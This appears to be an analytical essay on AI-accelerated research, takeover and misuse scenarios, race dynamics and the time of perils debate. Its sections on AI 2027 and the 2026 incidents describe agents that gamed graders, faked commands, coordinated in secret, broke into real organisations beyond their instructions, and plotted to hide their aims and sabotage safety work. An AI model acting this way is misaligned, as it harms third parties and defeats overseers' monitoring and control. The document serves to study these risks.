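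When AI does 26% of the work, its effect on the pace of research depends on the other 74%. Suppose AI does its share instantly and the staff move to the remaining tasks. If every task is essential and none can replace another, research goes at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). At a share of 90%, the limit would be ten times. Tadepalli's central assumption is that extra work on one task can partly make up for less on another, which raises the limit at 26% to about 2.2. Lifland's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 falls between the two limits for 26%, so it is at least plausible.

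Anthropic's index also gives a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate of how fast AI is taking over research tasks. In the model, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research that only humans can still do. Between March and August, the horizon would have doubled a little more than once at recent rates, but the share of Anthropic's work outside the AI-led category fell by only about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. The two measures use different standards for what counts as automated, but the gap suggests that Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 may be too high. Naam's finding that AI improved much more slowly on real tasks at OpenAI than benchmarks predicted also supports this.

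AI systems are also much better at some parts of research than at others. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did, and an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. But GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Hard tasks like these could become the bottleneck as AI takes over the easier ones.

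Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links: the effect of extra research on algorithms, of better algorithms on AI's abilities, and of more capable AI on research. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. On their rough calibration, that would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

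Because these gains compound, the shortfall is larger than the difference between 9% and 15% suggests. The index rises by about 15 points a year. At 9% per point, research productivity would grow 3.6-fold in a year, while the threshold of 15% per point requires eightfold growth. The true figure could be below 9% if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, as the gap between self-reports and measured progress at Anthropic suggests. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough in September to sustain an acceleration, but they think it was getting stronger.

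METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled doesn't contradict them, because AI tools can double the speed of research once without making it keep accelerating. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a pace that kept rising while staff and compute stayed the same, but AI companies have been adding both quickly.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI may get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the broader work that affects the economy. Some of those gains are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. An acceleration of this kind would bring forward fewer dangers than one in which all of AI's abilities improved together.

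### Why safety work and institutions might fall behind

Faster AI research would be more dangerous if institutions didn't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of change into a decade. Nuclear weapons show why that would strain institutions. Twenty-three years passed between the first atomic test and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. At ten times the speed, the same weapons would have appeared in little more than two years, but diplomats would still have needed as long as they did to negotiate.

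AI could help people respond faster. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if people had assistants that thought a hundred times as fast as they did, society would change faster, but not a hundred times faster, because humans would still think at their usual speed. Legislators would still have to read a proposal, argue about it and vote. Governments can prepare some laws and emergency plans in advance, but only for problems they have foreseen.

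Kokotajlo thinks a few months of research would not be enough to make superintelligence safe, for three reasons. Engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail and fixing the fault, but a misaligned AI that understands its situation might behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers would see no fault to fix. Kokotajlo also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. Four restarts at three months each would take a year. Safety measures may also require extra time or compute.

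He estimates that the work will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers alone might not finish it in a decade. If they had a billion already aligned AI researchers that thought a hundred times as fast, he thinks a few years might be enough. These are guesses, since nobody has solved the problem or measured how long any part of it takes.

AI can speed up safety research too, as the AI safety result that Chan and colleagues cite shows. This is most likely to work where researchers can score an answer quickly. They have no such score for whether an AI is hiding its aims, and an AI researcher with hidden aims could give misleading results. Kokotajlo's few years therefore begin only after people have built AI researchers they can trust. His argument depends more on how long that takes than on how fast the AI researchers work afterwards.

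Outside AI research, some dangers would speed up less than others. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialised materials and regulators' approval before it could transform other technologies. These delays give people time only if they slow the danger, not just the defence. AI can look for software weaknesses and write repairs at similar speeds, but organisations still have to install the repairs. AI might also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

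## What could go irreversibly wrong?

Most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild and change the rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes four ways advanced AI could take that chance away. People could lose control of AI systems, a small group could use AI to seize power permanently, great powers could fight a war over AI, or someone could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Competition adds to all four dangers because it gives developers a reason to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

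### Losing control of AI

The best-known account of how people might lose control of AI is the scenario in *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI agents help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. By January 2027, a newer system, Agent-2, triples the pace. OpenBrain trains each system to follow written goals and rules, but it can't look inside a system to check whether the training worked, so it can only watch how the system behaves. Its safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the sense of an arms race grows.

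OpenBrain then develops superhuman coders and, by September, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 no longer reasons in English, so its overseers can't follow its thinking. Its training has rewarded success at research, and it cares more about that success than about the rules. It hides this and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims. Researchers find inconclusive evidence that it is sabotaging safety work. With China close behind, a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

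The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor that is loyal to it. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee stops using Agent-4, and OpenBrain goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power over the world.

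The scenario's early steps resemble what has happened since. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026 lies between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027, although the scenario counts only better algorithms. METR also tested the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the same work, adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions.

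METR also found that the most advanced models still relied on readable reasoning for hard tasks. In an experiment, one of its researchers played a rogue AI inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. If the monitors had also been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Much of the present protection therefore depends on AI systems continuing to reason in words.

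No theft on the scale of the one in the scenario has come to light. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the behaviour of its models. The companies obtained the models' answers, which they could use as training data, but not the models themselves.

| Step in the scenario | Status in late 2026 | Reason |
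|---|---|---|
| AI agents speed up AI research | Observed | METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, though the size is disputed |
| Developers can't be sure that AI has learned their rules | Observed | Agents often break rules on hard tasks |
| AI agents could run without permission | Partly observed | METR thought small rogue deployments plausible |
| A rival state steals a leading model | Conjectural | Known copying involves models' answers |
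| AI surpasses every human AI researcher | Disputed | Forecasts range from 2027 to decades away |
| AI reasons in a form that people can't read | Conjectural | Leading models still used words in early 2026 |
| AI has lasting aims of its own and hides them | Disputed | Researchers disagree about the incidents of 2026 |
| AI builds successors that share its aims | Conjectural | No known case |
| AI takes over, or people stop it in time | Conjectural | No known case |

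Not all of these steps are necessary. A company could lose control of its AI without any theft, and a rogue system would not have to outperform every human researcher if its developers had stopped checking its work. Lasting goals are harder to leave out, because a system that stops when its task ends has no reason to keep power.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts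 of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The trouble began with faulty tasks. The test required agents to attack each program through one particular weakness, and its designers estimate that this was impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the right answer to any task, but they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer reached that way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

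The agents also cooperated in ways that did nothing for their own scores. Some gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more time left. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, all apparently small trials of a way to fool the grader. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

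Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents doing something similar. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by software developer Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw signs of possible deception and had not expected such severe behaviour.

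Anthropic also disclosed, at the end of July, that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By then, METR had documented dozens of lesser incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

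### Did the agents have lasting aims?

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents will break into other people's systems when this seems useful for a task. AISI's test conditions partly explain what its agents did. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had switched off some safeguards, given the agents internet access and not told them what they were forbidden to do online. The behaviour of the agents at OpenAI is harder to excuse, because their instructions allowed only one method of attack and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

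The evidence that agents wanted power for its own sake is much weaker. Almost everything they did at OpenAI was meant to help them or other agents pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, wrote that they seemed to be trying to fool the grader and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In June, METR had said that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme steps to gain long-term power. But that was before the July attack, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

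Cotra (2026), one of the two METR investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She felt that, with this attack, AI had come more than halfway from the simple cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full takeover. She expects leading agents to be capable of a lasting, hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company by about early 2027. The rogue agents could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models, which would then hide the deployment better. As the company handed more work to AI, the rogue agents could come to control the development of future systems. By then governments and armies might depend on those systems too.

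A commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that agents try very hard to complete a task and find that communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader all help. This fits the evidence better, because the agents' reasons nearly always related to the test. The explanation would be less comforting if tasks were longer. An agent running a company's research for a year would have reasons to keep its access and avoid being shut down throughout, even if it cared only about the research.

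People stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents still went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that. A takeover would become permanent once nobody could stop it. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, and in Cotra's account of what might happen, AI systems run the security tools, train their own replacements and do work that governments can't manage without. People could also reach that point gradually by handing AI systems one job after another.

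### Why competitors cut corners

A developer that takes such warnings seriously may still carry on because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

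A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a competitor's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Both begin with a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.9 on average and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance is worth 0.009. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut is worth making, so both teams make it. They keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at:

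s = μ / (e × n) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

The chance of disaster is now 50%. Neither team is more likely to win than when it started, because both have made the same cuts to safety. Each now has an expected payoff of 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had chosen full safety.

The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for other cases. When the formula for s gives a value above 1, the teams choose full safety.

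| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make a disaster more likely here, and lower enmity between them makes it less likely. The risk also falls when skill matters more, because cutting safety then gives a team less of an advantage. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut safety.

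Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's skills. The leader's safety level then depends on how far ahead it is. With e = 1, a leader whose skill exceeds the next team's by 0.2 can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving that team a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. Independent assessments of how fast a company is moving could therefore increase the pressure on its competitors. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

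Nobody knows the real value of μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work well in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. A company has a commercial reason to prevent its AI from hacking customers, because it would lose business, but it has less reason to prevent a fault that appears only after the AI has become very powerful.

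The model also assumes that the teams agree about how dangerous their AI is. Real developers disagree, and those that think the danger is small will give up safety most readily. The contest in the model happens only once, and the teams can't negotiate, spy on each other or stop halfway. The model is better evidence that careful people can end up taking large risks than of how large those risks are.

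### Are the US and China really in a race?

American officials often describe AI development as a race with China. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson, who quote him, think the comparison is mistaken because AI has no finish line. Leads tend to be short because ideas spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but competitors could see from its success what was possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

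They also argue that talk of a race can create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which seems to confirm the other's fear.

If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads will be short, a developer loses little by coming second and has less reason to cut corners. The argument is weaker if AI speeds up AI research. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the current pace. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent such a lead from lasting, but existing estimates of the returns to research are too uncertain to settle the matter. Even if Washington and Beijing stopped competing, American companies would still compete with each other. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is racing its American competitors as well as China.

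### Seizing power without followers

Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help. Soldiers must obey orders and officials must keep the government running, and a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

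Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate in a coup. AI systems could plan operations, monitor opponents and do officials' work, while drones and robots replaced soldiers. A head of state could demand military AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in a model, which might pass it on to the systems it helps to build. Or a few executives could keep sole access to an AI far more capable than any their government has.

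These dangers arise in the critical period because automated AI research could give one company or government a large lead. If AI does most of the research, fewer employees will be able to notice a plot and report it.

Past dictators lost power when their supporters deserted them, their subjects rebelled or they died. AI soldiers might never desert, AI surveillance could expose a rebellion early, and AI officials could keep following a dictator's instructions after his death. If the regime also controlled the rest of the world, no foreign power could remove it.

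All of this is conjecture, and a coup would face practical limits. Armies today consist mostly of people, and an AI can't hold a city without machines to carry out its plans. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, though someone with enough access might retrain it. Solving misalignment would not remove the danger of a coup. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee is left with this kind of power.

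Keeping the most powerful AI in a few hands can reduce the risk of misuse, but it can also make a lasting bad regime more likely. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low and the risk of such a regime as high if the US government runs a single national AI project. They rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of such a regime as moderate if private companies continue with little regulation.

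### War before a rival pulls ahead

A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has a reason to attack while it still can. The rival may promise not to use its advantage, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state facing an apparent superweapon might decide that striking first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, gave it better odds than waiting.

How tempted a government is to attack a rival that may pull ahead depends on how bad it expects the war to be. Suppose it rates the present peace at 1, subjugation at 0 and a nuclear war at 0.1. If q is the chance that the rival will pull ahead and subjugate it, waiting is worth 1 − q, so a nuclear strike looks better only if q is above 90%. But if the government thinks it could stop the rival by bombing a few data centres, and rates that outcome at 0.7, an attack looks better once q is above 30%. Governments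 are therefore more likely to be tempted by a limited attack, which could become a nuclear war if the other side retaliates. MAIM, the proposal for deterrence through sabotage, relies on states being willing to make such attacks.

Fast AI progress makes the problem worse by leaving little time to find out how large q is. A government could also misjudge it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, because many Chinese, Russian and American nuclear systems are not connected to networks. But a government that falsely believed its arsenal was about to become useless would have the same motive to strike.

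Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and Ord rates its existential risk far below that of AI. A war over AI could do permanent damage in other ways. A government might give control of its weapons to AI systems it has barely tested, or the winner might use its AI to rule the world indefinitely.

### Biological and cyber weapons

Releasing an engineered pathogen is the form of misuse most likely to cause extinction, because the pathogen could spread far beyond the release site. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their leading models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These precautions did not establish that a novice with AI could succeed. Making a pathogen takes laboratory skill and materials as well as instructions. More capable AI could help with the laboratory skill by finding mistakes and suggesting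 what to try next.

The evidence for cyberattacks is more direct, since AI agents have already broken into a real company's servers. METR found that the agents took about half a day to go from first gaining working access to Hugging Face's files to running their own programs on its servers. A cyberattack alone is unlikely to be an existential catastrophe, because people can usually repair or replace computers. It could still lead to one if the attackers stole a dangerous AI model or disrupted a country's nuclear warning systems.

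Safeguards at AI companies cover only the models kept on the companies' own servers. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release very capable models openly unless governments intervene. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it, and users can train away its refusal to help with weapons. If a defence against engineered pathogens took five years to develop, anyone with a copy of the model would have five years to use it before the defence was ready.

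## Does the danger pass once the period is over?

Getting through the critical period would be worth far more if the danger then stayed low than if new dangers of the same size kept arriving. Many people who work on existential risk expect the danger to fall and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that they have not given good enough reasons for this expectation, and that if the danger doesn't stay low, a high level of risk weakens their case for putting existential risk ahead of other problems.

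### Thorstad's model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same chance, r, of ending in extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

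At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of the later ones, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore:

f × r × v/r = f × v

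Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If the risk is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When risk is high, the same proportional cut prevents more of it, but the future it protects is worth less because a later catastrophe is more likely to end it.

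High risk seems to weaken the case even more if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.05v when it falls from 20% to 19%, but 0.5v when it falls from 2% to 1%.

Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and the hundredth a hundred times as much, the action gains 0.5v, where v is the value of this century. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5v, and the same proportional cut would gain almost 50,000v if the risk were 0.2% per century. With constant value and a 20% risk, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every century would gain only 0.56v.

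Existential risk is still important, since a tenth of the value of a century of human life is a great deal. Thorstad sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe, but he disputes the claim that such prevention is astronomically more valuable than work like reducing poverty. In the simple model, lowering this century's risk by one trillionth gains a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

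### What a time of perils adds

The result changes if the risk falls later. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v, of which 999v comes from later centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and gains 20v, 200 times as much as before. If the later risk falls only to 10% a century, surviving this century is worth 10v and the gain is 0.2v.

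Thorstad's general formula covers a dangerous period of N centuries:

gain = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

V is the value of the future after the dangerous period. The first part of the formula is never more than v, so any very large gain has to come from the second part, the better chance of reaching the safe period. If the risk during the dangerous period is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the following amounts.

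| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2v | 0.2v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 0.1v |

A long dangerous period removes nearly all of the gain because humanity probably won't live through it. If the risk is 20% a century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000.

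The risk also has to stay low. If it is 0.1% for ten centuries and then returns to 20%, the gain is only 0.3v.

Many AI researchers expect the dangerous period to last years or decades, which easily meets the condition that it be short. Their case therefore depends on how far the risk would fall afterwards and whether it would stay at that level.

### Wealth, space and wisdom

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain what will bring these technologies under control.

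Thorstad considers growing wealth among the best explanations. It comes from an economic model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020, in which risk depends on how much people consume (C) and how much safety they produce (H):

risk = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β

The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety work lowers it, respectively. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they put more workers and research into safety. Humanity could then have a good chance of surviving indefinitely even if the risk fell gradually, as long as it kept falling fast enough.

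Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, so Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea. The 2025 model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner ties risk directly to technology, so the objection about consumption applies less to it. Thorstad also doubts that governments would spend as much on safety as the 2020 model requires. Each country would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians facing an election have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now.

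Space settlement would protect humanity from disasters that strike a single planet. But Ord puts existential risk from natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 a century, against 1 in 6 from all sources. Thorstad thinks an AI able to take over Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from one to another, but building them would take millennia. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that existential risks are multiplying so fast that humanity needs some major change to survive in the long run. Humanity's need for such a change doesn't make it likely to arrive in time.

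Sagan and Ord also hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. He gives the example of international unity. A world government would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, so it might care up to 20 times as much about existential risk. Compared with India or China, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Both figures are well short of the change that the hypothesis needs.

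This calculation probably understates the value of unity, because it includes how much a government cares about catastrophe but leaves out the danger that competition creates. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers take large risks because they fear losing to each other, and a single developer would have no reason to take them. But Thorstad is right that Ord has not shown why we should expect such unity soon.

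### Shulman's reasons

Carl Shulman, one of the co-authors of that race model, gives a more concrete case for a lasting fall. In a comment on *the discount rate is not zero*, a post on the EA Forum, Shulman argues that the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gives seven reasons:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
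- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to live through a nuclear winter.
- Local production will let supply chains recover quickly.
- Space colonies will survive disasters elsewhere.
- Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats.
- Advanced technology will make policies stable, so that AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

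By Ord's estimates, natural disasters and nuclear winter are small parts of the present risk, so removing them would not lower the total much. Protection against biological threats matters more, because Ord rates pandemics as the largest danger after AI. It is also technically plausible, since clean air and a sealed building stop a virus whether it evolved naturally or was engineered. But people would have to install the equipment almost everywhere and keep it working.

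Most of the expected fall in risk therefore has to come from aligned AI and stable policies. Thorstad's paper leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. His objections to the arguments from wealth, space and wisdom could all be right and still not settle whether the danger from AI is temporary.

### Could aligned AI keep the risk low?

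An AI powerful enough to destroy humanity might be powerful enough to protect it if it had the right aims. The research organisation Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that this version of the time of perils hypothesis may need. Several concern whether a long future would be good, including whether animals and digital minds would have bearable lives. Five are most directly relevant to whether the danger would pass.

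For the danger to pass, aligned AI would have to be able to deal with the other existential risks and stop anyone from building a dangerous misaligned AI. It would have to stay aligned through every update and replacement. It would also have to stay out of the hands of bad actors forever, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a tyrant who gains control of it. Finally, it would have to notice every unknown danger in time.

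Rethink Priorities doesn't estimate the probability of each premise, but thinks the whole argument may well have a probability below 1%. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 1.8%. At 75% each, it would be 0.6%.

These multiplications can mislead. The report calls its premises placeholders and accepts that some may be unnecessary. They also aren't independent, because an AI that could defeat every misaligned competitor would probably be good at finding new dangers and resisting theft. Even if the five premises about safety were independent, and each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be a 33% chance that all five were true. The low figure for the full list is a poor guide to whether the danger would pass, because much of the doubt behind it is about the value of the future and how dangerous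 AI is now.

Rethink Priorities notes that developers may have to give up some of an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which could leave it too weak to deal with the other risks. People might also have to accept close surveillance so that AI could stop weapons from being built. If voters refused, the danger could remain even though the technology to end it existed.

### How much does a small chance count?

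The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the time of perils hypothesis does not have to be probable to matter, because even a 1% chance of an enormously valuable future can dominate the expected value of reducing risk today.

In Thorstad's own model, the result depends heavily on the size of that future. If there is a 1% chance that the later risk falls to 0.1% a century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has an expected gain of about 0.3v, which is three times the gain in the simple model but hardly astronomical. If there is instead a 1% chance that the later risk falls to one in ten million a century, the gain is about 2,000v. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog assigns a 0.01% chance to a far larger future, with 10^52 happy people. On that assumption, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^28 lives.

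Thorstad replied in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He argues that the hypothesis combines several strong claims, namely that risk is 10–20% this century, will fall within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of that level, and will then stay there for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to put the probability that all of them are true near 1%, or even near one in 10^15.

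He also points out that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. He gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and puts its probability below one in 10^100. People can ignore this scenario without inventing an equally wonderful future to cancel it out, because nobody has offered any evidence for it. If an argument depends on three independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

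In the comments on the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad's paper had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", but a claim with inconclusive arguments behind it may still have a 1% or 40% chance of being true. Even an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), had said only that the hypothesis was "probably false". Yetter-Chappell added that the carol scenario is far less credible than a time of perils.

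Yetter-Chappell is right that a claim can have a non-negligible chance of being true even if an argument fails to establish it. Thorstad is also right that assigning a claim a 1% chance needs some support. Human history gives some support for a fall in risk, since humanity has lasted about 300,000 years and the risk must have been far below 20% a century for most of that time. But it gives little support for a risk of one in ten million once people have far more powerful technology.

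Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state if it survives, so he isn't relying on a tiny chance. He also cites a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about averaging over uncertain rates. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is almost zero in the first case and 90% in the second, so the average is about 45%. Being unsure of the rate therefore roughly halves the chance of a long future, whereas using the average rate of about 5% would imply near-certain extinction.

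### Dangers that could outlast the transition

People could lose influence for decades after the transition even if no misaligned AI tries to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spread through human minds. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens.

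A government, for example, might raise most of its revenue from AI companies instead of from wages. A strike would then barely reduce its revenue, and the companies could use their profits to lobby for rules that favoured them further. People who tried to slow the process might lose business to competitors who did not. Aligning AI, in the narrow sense of making it follow instructions, would not prevent this, because it could happen without any AI plotting against anyone or disobeying its owner.

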